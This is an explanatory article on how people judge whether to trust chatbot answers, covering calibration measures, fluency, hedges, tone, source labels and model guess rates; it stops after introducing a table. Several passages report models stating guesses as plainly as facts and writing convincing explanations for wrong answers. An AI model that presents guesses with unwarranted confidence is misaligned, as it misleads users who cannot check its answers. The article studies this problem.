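# How people judge whether to trust a chatbot's answer, and whether that trust carries over to other subjects

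## What it means to trust a chatbot the right amount

Trust in a chatbot is a person's belief that an answer, or the chatbot giving it, is reliable. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text. They answer questions about medicine, tax law or car repair in the same fluent prose, but some of the answers are wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists study how people decide which answers to believe, and they have taken many of their terms from older research on autopilots and factory controls.

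A person who asks a chatbot a question is usually in no position to check the answer. Suppose she asks when applications for a grant close, and the chatbot replies that, according to the agency's official notice, they close on Friday. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses a reply like this to show how an answer can refer to a document without providing it. She could look up the notice, but then she would have had little need for the chatbot. If she doesn't, she can judge the answer only by its mention of a notice, its confident wording, and what she remembers of how earlier answers turned out. In a worldwide survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), 66% of employees relied on a language model's output without verifying it.

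### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reviewed several decades of research on people working with machines and concluded that beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, which shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. They used "trust" for the attitude, meaning the expectation that a machine or person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person could lose by it. For a chatbot that answers questions, the underlying belief is the useful part, because a belief that an answer is 80% likely to be right can be compared with how often such answers are right.

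Reliance is acting on an answer or adopting it, whether or not one believes it. Lee and See's operators sometimes trusted an automatic controller but left it off because they had no time to turn it on or because doing so wasn't worth the effort. Conversely, a student with an hour left before a deadline may hand in an answer she only half believes.

Users themselves confuse believing an answer with being willing to act on it. One of the 192 people whom Ryser and colleagues surveyed about ChatGPT reported trusting it 100% when a mistake would not matter, and 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. But a chatbot does not become less accurate when the stakes are higher, unless the important questions are also harder. Higher stakes should instead change how sure a person needs to be before acting. For example, a 75% chance of being right is enough when choosing a film but far too low when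 choosing a dose of medicine.

The same confusion affects how trust is measured. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, tested a six-statement questionnaire on 1,000 people in the United States and named one of its two components "reliance on LLMs", although it records agreement with statements, not what people did with an answer. Behaviour doesn't reliably show what people believe either. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot had said something checkable, and found that users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. The users who carried on may have believed the answer, not cared, or checked it elsewhere. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily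 show whether people follow the advice when they should.

### Calibration, discrimination and specificity

Trust can be too high or too low, and Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

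Calibration is the match between how much people trust answers and how often those answers are right. A person who gives a chatbot's answers a 70% chance of being correct, on average, is well calibrated if about 70% of them are correct. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the machine can do and distrust when it falls short.

Discrimination is the ability to trust correct answers more than wrong ones. Lee and See's closest term is resolution, meaning how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a machine's performance can vary widely while trust hardly changes. Discrimination has little to do with how trusting a person is in general. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while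 low scorers caught 18.7%. They call the result unexpected and suggest that highly trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

Specificity is how closely differences in a person's trust between subjects or tasks match real differences in accuracy. When it is low, Lee and See write, a person's trust reflects the whole system and not its separate functions. An autopilot at least has distinct modes, whereas a chatbot takes questions on any subject through the same text box. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this versatility can foster an "illusion of universal competence". Lee and See also apply specificity to time, meaning that trust should follow changes in the machine. This is hard when a company replaces the model behind a chatbot and keeps the name.

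### Authority cues and cue validity

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). A user who cannot check answers learns little about performance, and hardly anyone can follow the process. Users may therefore rely heavily on authority cues, which are signs of competence other than the content of the answer, such as a title, a confident tone or a citation.

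Cue validity is how well a cue predicts that an answer is correct. One simple measure is the share of answers with the cue that are correct minus the share of answers without it that are correct. If 80% of answers with a citation are correct, compared with 60% of answers without one, citations have a validity of 20 percentage points. A cue that appears on every answer from a chatbot can't help readers tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, even if the cue makes every answer sound expert.

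The cues people use may not be valid. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that the features of an explanation that predicted a correct answer differed from those that people trusted. Chatbots also produce cues far more readily than evidence. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the replies they examined invoked research, reports or experts, while 1.33% included a written-out web address, although some links that users saw may be missing from the saved conversations.

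Experiments on authority cues are much older than chatbots. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics and attributed the same text to different sources. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine was attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for some readers and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. The students learned the facts about equally well, answering 84.0% of quiz questions correctly after trusted sources and 81.5% after distrusted ones. But the net share of cases in which opinion shifted towards the article's position was 23.0% with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. Four weeks later the gap had almost gone, as agreement with the trusted sources had faded and agreement with the distrusted ones had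 grown. Hovland and Weiss thought this was probably because readers no longer connected the argument with its source.

The main figures come from only 61 students. No group read the articles without a source, so the experiment cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name made readers more likely to believe an article or *Pravda*'s made them less likely to. The trusted sources also wrote on subjects more or less within their own fields, a physicist on atomic power and a medical journal on drugs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Oppenheimer's name would have helped an article about cinemas, another of the four topics.

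Hovland's group at Yale went on to study persuasion in terms of who says what to whom, an approach that still appears in eCampusOntario's open textbook. Macmillan's social psychology textbook describes a credible source as one that people see as both expert and trustworthy. Later research examined credibility on the web. In their summary of it, Biswas and Lin credit Metzger and Flanagin with showing why people rely on rules of thumb when evaluating a source takes effort. A web search at least gives readers separate documents to compare, whereas a chatbot may make a claim, name an authority for it and describe the evidence in the same reply.

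### How researchers measure it

Suppose a person gives each answer a probability of being right. The simplest measure of calibration is then

mean confidence − accuracy

where a positive result means overconfidence. Its weakness is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Take a user who gives 90% to fifty answers, of which 25 are right, and 50% to fifty others, of which 45 are right. Mean confidence is 70%, accuracy is 70% and the difference is zero, though the user has things backwards.

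Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and confₘ and accₘ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. The user above has an ECE of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40, where a perfect score is 0. Because ECE uses absolute differences, it measures the size of the error but not its direction.

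For discrimination, the usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve ("receiver operating characteristic") plots the share of right answers a person would accept against the share of wrong ones, as the person's bar for acceptance comes down. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

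AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The user who tends to trust wrong answers more than right ones scores 0.26. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both ECE and AUC. On both measures, people's confidence in the models' answers scored worse than the models' own confidence.

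Reliance needs measures based on what people do. Over-reliance is accepting an answer that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting an answer that is right:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers

Neither rate means much alone, since a person who rejects every answer never over-relies. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of skill in using AI, therefore requires a test to score both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

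Researchers calculate reliance rates from different sets of cases. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten scored final decisions roughly as above, whatever the person had thought beforehand. Another ten had people answer alone first, then looked at the cases where the AI disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the possible outcomes. A person who starts out right and gets wrong advice either keeps their answer or over-relies, and a person who starts out wrong and gets right advice either switches or wrongly keeps their answer. Asking for a first answer separates people whom the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it. The method suits chatbots less well, because someone who asks a question out of ignorance often has no first answer. It also yields numbers that look quite different. The 1.7% over-reliance rate for teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*,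 for example, is a share of all the times they were right to begin with.

All these measures treat an answer as entirely right or entirely wrong, and assume the user either accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues object that real replies are often partly right, that a chatbot's influence can build up over many turns, and that there is no correct answer against which to check advice on a career or a marriage. One measure they propose is how much of the chatbot's text remains in the person's final text. The older measures still work for factual questions.

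### Two users of one chatbot

A chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Ana accepts 66 of the 70 right answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. Ben accepts 70 answers at random, so about 49 of them are right and 21 are wrong. Because Ana and Ben only accept or reject each answer, we use their acceptance rates in place of mean confidence, and the AUC is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

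| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 66 | 49 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 24 | 21 |
| Acceptance rate minus accuracy | +20 points | 0 |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 70% |
| Under-reliance rate | 6% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Answers handled correctly | 72 | 58 |

Ben's acceptance rate exactly matches the chatbot's accuracy, but he cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Ana accepts far too many answers but still does better than Ben, because most of the few she rejects are wrong. Her judgment helps only a little, though, since she handled 72 answers correctly and would have handled 70 correctly by accepting everything.

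Ben could get the same row of numbers without choosing at random. Suppose 70% of the chatbot's answers carry a citation, citations are as common on wrong answers as on right ones, and Ben accepts exactly the answers that have one. He would feel that he was using a standard, but it wouldn't help him tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who can judge answers only by cues can't separate right from wrong any better than those cues allow.

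How we judge Ana's trust can depend on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong answer does three times the harm of rejecting a right one, her errors add up to 24 × 3 + 4 = 76 units of harm, more than the 70 units from rejecting every answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures to compare with Ana's. It pools ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes, and measures people's ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from their general willingness to take it. When people's first judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. They leaned the opposite way from Ana, who accepts nearly everything, but the average of 34% and 80% is 57%, the same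 as her AUC. Urging Ana to be more sceptical, or these people to be more open, would mainly exchange one kind of error for the other. The comparison is loose, because the advice in these datasets came as labels or probabilities and people had already committed to a judgment, which may have made them stubborn.

### One chatbot, two subjects

Now suppose 50 of the 100 questions are about history, where the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and 50 are about tax law, where it is right 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 70%. A third user, Carl, gives every answer a 70% chance of being right. His mean confidence equals the chatbot's accuracy, and his expected calibration error is zero because all his ratings fall in one bin and 70% of the answers in that bin are right. But his confidence is 20 points too low on history and 20 points too high on tax law.

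If Carl double-checks every answer that he thinks is less than 75% likely to be right, he checks all 100, including fifty history answers of which only five are wrong. If he lowers the threshold to 65%, he checks none and accepts 25 wrong answers about tax. He is well calibrated overall only if he asks about both subjects equally often. In the month when he does his tax return and asks only about tax, he is overconfident by 20 points.

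If Carl learned the two accuracies and expected 90% on history and 50% on tax, his AUC over the 100 answers would rise from 0.50 to 0.74, though he still couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one within either subject. Ana, who judges answer by answer, gets 0.57. Specificity can therefore improve discrimination considerably, and it requires only a fair idea of how good the chatbot is at a subject, not expertise in the subject itself.

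People can check a chatbot most easily on subjects they already know, but they need it most on other subjects. Say that Carl knows a lot of history and no tax law. He can see that the chatbot gets nine in ten history questions right, but he has no such record for tax. If he assumes it is also 90% accurate on tax, when it is really 50% accurate, his estimate is 40 points too high. This is an example of transfer, a change in trust on one subject caused by a cue or by experience on another. Transfer can be reasonable. If chatbots that did well on history also tended to do well on tax law, a good record in history would be some evidence about tax, and Carl would be right to move his estimate part of the way toward 90%. Experiments can measure how much people actually change their trust.

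## How wording, length and tone affect belief

Carl knows history but no tax law, so he doesn't know how often the chatbot has been right about tax. He can notice how easy its answers are to read, how long they are, and how sure and friendly they sound. These features affect how much people believe an answer, even though they contain no information about tax law. Researchers can measure the effect by changing an answer's wording while keeping its content the same.

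### Why fluent text seems true

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz asked people whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. People said yes more often when the colour of the letters made the statement easy to read.

The usual explanation is that a statement is often easy to take in because the reader has seen it before, and a statement that many people repeat is more likely to be true than one chosen at random. Fluent writing can also be a fair sign that a human author knows the subject. A student who hasn't understood photosynthesis usually writes a vague or halting paragraph about it.

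Language models write fluently whether or not they have the facts. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of errors in chatbots' answers, traces this partly to their training to predict the next piece of a text. That training favours coherence over accuracy, so a chatbot can describe a tax relief that doesn't exist as fluently as one that does. If its wrong answers read as well as its right ones, fluency doesn't help readers tell them apart, and a reader who accepts whatever reads well will accept nearly every wrong answer.

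In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators recognised errors less often as answers became more plausible and fluent. The more polished answers may have contained subtler errors, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the prose misled the evaluators.

### What the model's probabilities show and its readers miss

Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in a language model's answers with a measure of how strongly the model favoured each answer. Researchers can derive this measure from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next pieces of text, but chatbot users normally see only the text.

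The experiments used three models that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and Google's PaLM 2. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, with a difficulty that ranges from high school to professional exams. For these questions the researchers took the probability of the letter that the model chose and divided it by the total for all four letters:

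model confidence = p(chosen letter) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions, which have no options to compare. The researchers therefore showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and calculated

model confidence = p(true) / [p(true) + p(false)]

The researchers then selected 350 multiple-choice questions for each of the first two models and 336 trivia questions for the third, covering a range of model confidence levels. In the first round, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. One question asked what two carts have in common after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity" and added several sentences about momentum.

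The table shows expected calibration error (lower is better) and AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The rows for matched wording come from a later analysis.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's probabilities | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers, ordinary wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
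| AUC: model's probabilities | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: readers, ordinary wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in calibration between model and readers the calibration gap. It was 0.160 for GPT-3.5, 0.137 for PaLM 2 and 0.024 for GPT-4o mini. On the multiple-choice questions, readers' error was mostly overconfidence. The discrimination gap, the difference in AUC, varied less between models, at 0.162, 0.144 and about 0.19 respectively. Given one right and one wrong answer, readers were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, whereas the models gave it the higher probability about 75% of the time. The models' probabilities therefore held information about which answers were right, but little of it reached readers through the prose.

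The researchers' choice of questions probably makes readers look more overconfident than they would be in daily use. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the model had low confidence. A reader who expected 85% accuracy would have been well calibrated on the larger sample but 22 points overconfident in the experiment. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why readers struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, since they saw plenty of both.

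Readers who thought they knew a subject did about as well as those who didn't. For GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the others, and their calibration error was nearly the same. Steyvers and colleagues measured knowledge only by people's own estimates, so real experts might have done better.

### Longer explanations

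In a second round, 179 other people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and expressed confidence. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Different people saw the same question with different versions of the explanation, so the comparison between lengths does not depend on which questions were easier.

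People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations. The Bayes factor, which is how many times as probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none, was 25 for long explanations over short ones and above 100 for short ones over the bare answer. But longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, a measure of this ability on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as probable if length made no difference.

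The length of a person's explanation can be a fair sign of knowledge, because someone who has never studied physics would struggle to write 100 words on colliding carts. A language model, however, can write 100 words in support of any of the four options. An explanation could still help a reader who knows enough physics to find a mistake in it, but most of these participants did not.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models explain wrong answers so convincingly. First, companies train models on people's choices between alternative answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. Second, once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which tested newer models such as Gemma 4 alongside older ones, fits the second suggestion. It found that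 the confidence models report is more closely related to their commitment to an answer than to whether the answer is right.

### Matching the words to the probabilities

In the second round, people's confidence clearly rose with the certainty of an explanation's opening words, from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues used this result to estimate the effect of basing a chatbot's wording on its internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, answers with a model confidence of up to 0.65 would get "not sure", those between 0.65 and 0.75 would get "somewhat sure", and those above 0.75 would get "sure".

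The researchers tested this by selecting, from the judgments they had already collected, those where the wording happened to match the rule, rather than by building such a chatbot. Among these, readers' calibration error fell and their AUC rose for all three models, as the table shows. The researchers had also picked the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, still better than the 0.589 with ordinary wording. In a further experiment, 81 people read ordinary explanations that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 had rewritten to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar.

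Matched wording helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because when they could see that an answer was doubtful, they had no better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

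The findings about readers may still apply to newer models. These models get many more of these questions right, which would reduce readers' overconfidence if readers expected the same accuracy as before. But greater accuracy would not by itself make readers less impressed by a long explanation of a wrong answer.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them use any source they liked (*"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 2024). Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

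One group saw the answers with no hedges. A second group saw half the answers begin with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". A third saw half begin with an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". A fourth saw no AI answers. The percentages below are the researchers' statistical estimates.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
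|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Reported doing their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Willingness to use the system, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had no statistically significant effect on accuracy or on agreement with the AI. Even with hedges, people who saw AI answers were no more accurate than people who saw none, largely because the wrong answers were so persuasive. When the AI didn't hedge, participants accepted 67% of its wrong answers, while the group without AI answered those same questions wrongly 35% of the time.

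The two kinds of hedge seem to have worked differently. In the impersonal group, people rejected 48.0% of the wrong answers that carried a hedge and 32.8% of those that did not. People who never saw a hedge rejected wrong answers at almost the same rate as the latter, so the impersonal hedge affected only the answers it was attached to. In the first-person group, people rejected 52.0% of the hedged wrong answers, but also 43.6% of the unhedged ones. Sometimes seeing "I'm not sure" may have made them warier of the whole system, which would fit with their being less willing to use it. Kim and colleagues describe this breakdown as exploratory, and its figures have wide margins of error.

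The researchers attached the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The gain in accuracy therefore cannot have come from information in the hedge. It probably came from extra checking, since people in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers, compared with 23.0% of unhedged ones.

Extra suspicion also helps when half of the answers are wrong, as they were in this study. Impersonal hedges raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 15.2 percentage points and lowered the acceptance rate for right ones by 11.7 points. If both errors matter equally, hedging at random helps only when more than about 43% of the answers are wrong. For first-person hedges, which changed these rates by 8.4 and 3.0 points, the threshold is about 26%. A chatbot that is right nine times out of ten would do harm by hedging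 at random, and would need to hedge mainly on its wrong answers to help.

Most participants assumed that the hedges carried information. Of the 186 people who saw them, 102 thought the system was having trouble with the question, for example because it had found conflicting sources. A few suspected other reasons, such as avoiding blame if the answer was wrong.

### One phrase, several meanings

A phrase such as "I'm pretty sure" has no fixed meaning, unlike a percentage on the screen. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how the meaning of such phrases shifts. They had people play a trivia game with an AI agent. Players saw a question and the opening of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, for no points.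 Each of the three experiments had 50 participants and used phrases that models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, often produced.

An earlier study by four of the same researchers, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. People also nearly always relied on plain statements with no such phrase, so readers will tend to treat a chatbot that never mentions doubt as certain.

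One of the *Rel-A.I.* experiments compared two agents that both used moderate phrases such as "I think it's". The first also used expressions of certainty, and the second also used expressions of doubt. People relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often from the doubtful agent. "I'm pretty sure" seems stronger from an agent that usually says "I'm not sure" than from one that usually says "I'm certain". But people preferred the confident agent overall. They rated its competence at 3.35 out of 5, against 2.45 for the doubtful agent, and 74% would work with it again, compared with 39.8% for the doubtful agent. A company that makes its chatbot more candid about doubt may therefore lose users, as the ratings in Kim and colleagues' experiment also suggest.

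In another experiment, the agents used the same phrases on different subjects. Players relied on moderate phrases 58.5% of the time for college mathematics and 49.6% for law. They relied on expressions of certainty 90.1% of the time for mathematics and 83.3% for law. The figures for religion were close to those for law. Philosophy was nearer to law on moderate phrases (52.7%) but nearer to mathematics on expressions of certainty (89.1%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of AI as a calculating machine, even though language models don't work like calculators. Players trusted the agents more on some subjects than others, but this isn't evidence of good specificity, which would require the agents to have been more accurate in mathematics by a similar amount.

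Players never saw an answer, so they could judge only by the phrase and the question. In ordinary use, people also read the rest of the reply, so a hedge probably has less influence. A reply may contain ten claims, and a single "I think" at the start doesn't show which of them is doubtful.

Models and people can also use the same phrase for different levels of certainty. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) examines these differences. If a model uses "very likely" for answers that are right 60% of the time and a reader takes it to mean 90%, the reader will be 30 points overconfident, even though the model uses the phrase consistently.

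### Conversational style

Tone can affect belief without expressing certainty or doubt. In the remaining *Rel-A.I.* experiment, one of two otherwise identical agents began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but they raised reliance by only 1.7% on average. Zhou and colleagues also report a 30% difference in reliance between people who saw the greeting agent as more competent and those who saw it as less competent. That difference is a correlation between two reactions to the agent, so it does not show that a greeting can increase reliance by 30%.

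*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) found that people rated false health information as more credible when a chatbot gave it in a more conversational style. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

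Liao and Sundar think the conversational style works by suppressing what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, they said it worked by making people feel they were dealing with another person. The two explanations are compatible, but the change suggests that the reason for the effect is less certain than the effect itself.

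The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the evidence, some could choose whether to click it, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had a choice did so. Some of them may have clicked because they already doubted the answer, but that would not explain the drop among people who had to click.

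Every answer in the experiment was false, so greater belief always meant more over-reliance. If a conversational style raises belief in true answers by the same amount, it makes people more trusting in general without making them worse at telling true answers from false ones. Testing this would require an experiment with both true and false answers.

Tone had no detectable effect in at least one other setting. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief they held with an AI model that argued against it. The researchers varied whether the model used a human-like conversational tone and whether they presented it as an AI tool or a human expert. People's confidence in their beliefs fell by a similar amount in every condition. These participants read facts and arguments about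 something they already had views on, whereas Liao and Sundar's participants received a reply to a question from a list. Tone may matter more when people have little else to judge by, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

### How informative a confident answer is now

If a model usually declines to answer when it doesn't have the facts, then the fact that it has answered is good evidence that it has them. A model that always guesses gives an answer either way, so readers can't infer anything from the fact that it answered.

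Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this behaviour, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version, reports what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

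Questions that the model answers correctly do not enter into it. The guess rate is therefore not the share of all answers that are wrong. To find how often a model's answers are right, we also need the share of questions it answers correctly. Leaving partial answers aside,

share of given answers that are right = a / [a + (1 − a) × g]

where a is the share of all questions that the model gets right and g is its guess rate.

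Leading models' guess rates differ widely. Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a guess rate of 59% in a November 2026 post, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The other rates in the table come from its October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. To isolate the effect of guessing, the last two columns use the same hypothetical accuracy of 60% for every model.

| Model | Guess rate | Questions declined | Given answers that are right |
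|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 16% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 20% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 36% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 38% | 97% |

A model that always guessed would be right in 60% of its answers. At Astra's guess rate, 72% of the answers given would be right, and at Argon's rate, 97% would be. But Argon's caution leaves 38% of the user's questions unanswered.

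Differences in accuracy can matter more than differences in guessing. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, gets 79% of the questions right and has the highest net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), 67. It therefore gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. That implies a guess rate of about 57%, close to Astra's, but about 87% of its full answers are right because it guesses on fewer questions.

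These figures come from hard factual questions, and Artificial Analysis has removed ones that had become too easy. Models get more everyday questions right and have fewer chances to guess, so the differences between them should be smaller there. The test also records whether a model answers but not how sure it sounds, so a model that added "I'm not sure" to its guesses would mislead people less than its guess rate suggests.

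When models state their guesses plainly, a reader can't judge how likely a plain answer is to be right without knowing which model gave it. Suppose she has used a model like Argon in the table for months and learned that its plain answers are nearly always right. If she switches to one like Astra and trusts its plain answers as much, she will expect 97% of them to be right, but only 72% are.

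## What titles, stated expertise and source labels do to trust

People who don't know how often a chatbot's answers are right may judge it by how it is presented. A company can sell it as a tax assistant, have it introduce itself with the title "Dr.", or label an answer as written by a doctor or an AI. A product name describes what the chatbot is for, a title implies a qualification, and an author label attributes a particular answer to a source.

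People who see a chatbot as expert tend to trust it. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh about seven possible influences on their trust. Perceived expertise and ethical risk predicted trust best, while the chatbot's reputation and its likeness to a human did not significantly predict it. But students may call ChatGPT expert because they already trust it, so testing whether a display of expertise creates trust requires an experiment.

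### Products sold as specialists

The idea that a specialist label changes how people judge content goes back to a study of televisions. In *Technology and Roles* (1996), Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Glenn Leshner showed some people news and entertainment on one set labelled for both. Others watched the same segments on two sets, one labelled for news and one for entertainment, and rated the content more favourably. The labels carried no information, since a television only displays programmes made by others.

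Those viewers rated how good the programmes seemed, not whether they believed them. The maker of a specialist chatbot can also improve its answers, whereas the maker of a specialist television doesn't control the programmes. SoFi, an American finance company, reports that its financial planners helped evaluate the answers of its AI guide, Coach (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, *Trustworthy FinAInce*, 2026). But a company can also call a general chatbot a "tax assistant" and add one line of instructions, and users see the same sort of name either way.

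Suppose half of the products sold as tax assistants get 80% of tax questions right, and the other half are renamed general chatbots that get 50%. Someone who knows only the name should expect 65% accuracy, which is 15 points too low for the real specialists and 15 points too high for the others. To know which kind they have, the user would need to find out how the company built the product.

### One answer under different author labels

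Author labels are easier to study because researchers can change the label while keeping the text the same. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, a model now several generations old, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged how accurate the AI's answers were. In the labelling experiment, 100 people each rated ten answers. Before the ratings, the researchers told each person that all ten came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, choosing the label at random regardless of who had written the answers.

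The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5.

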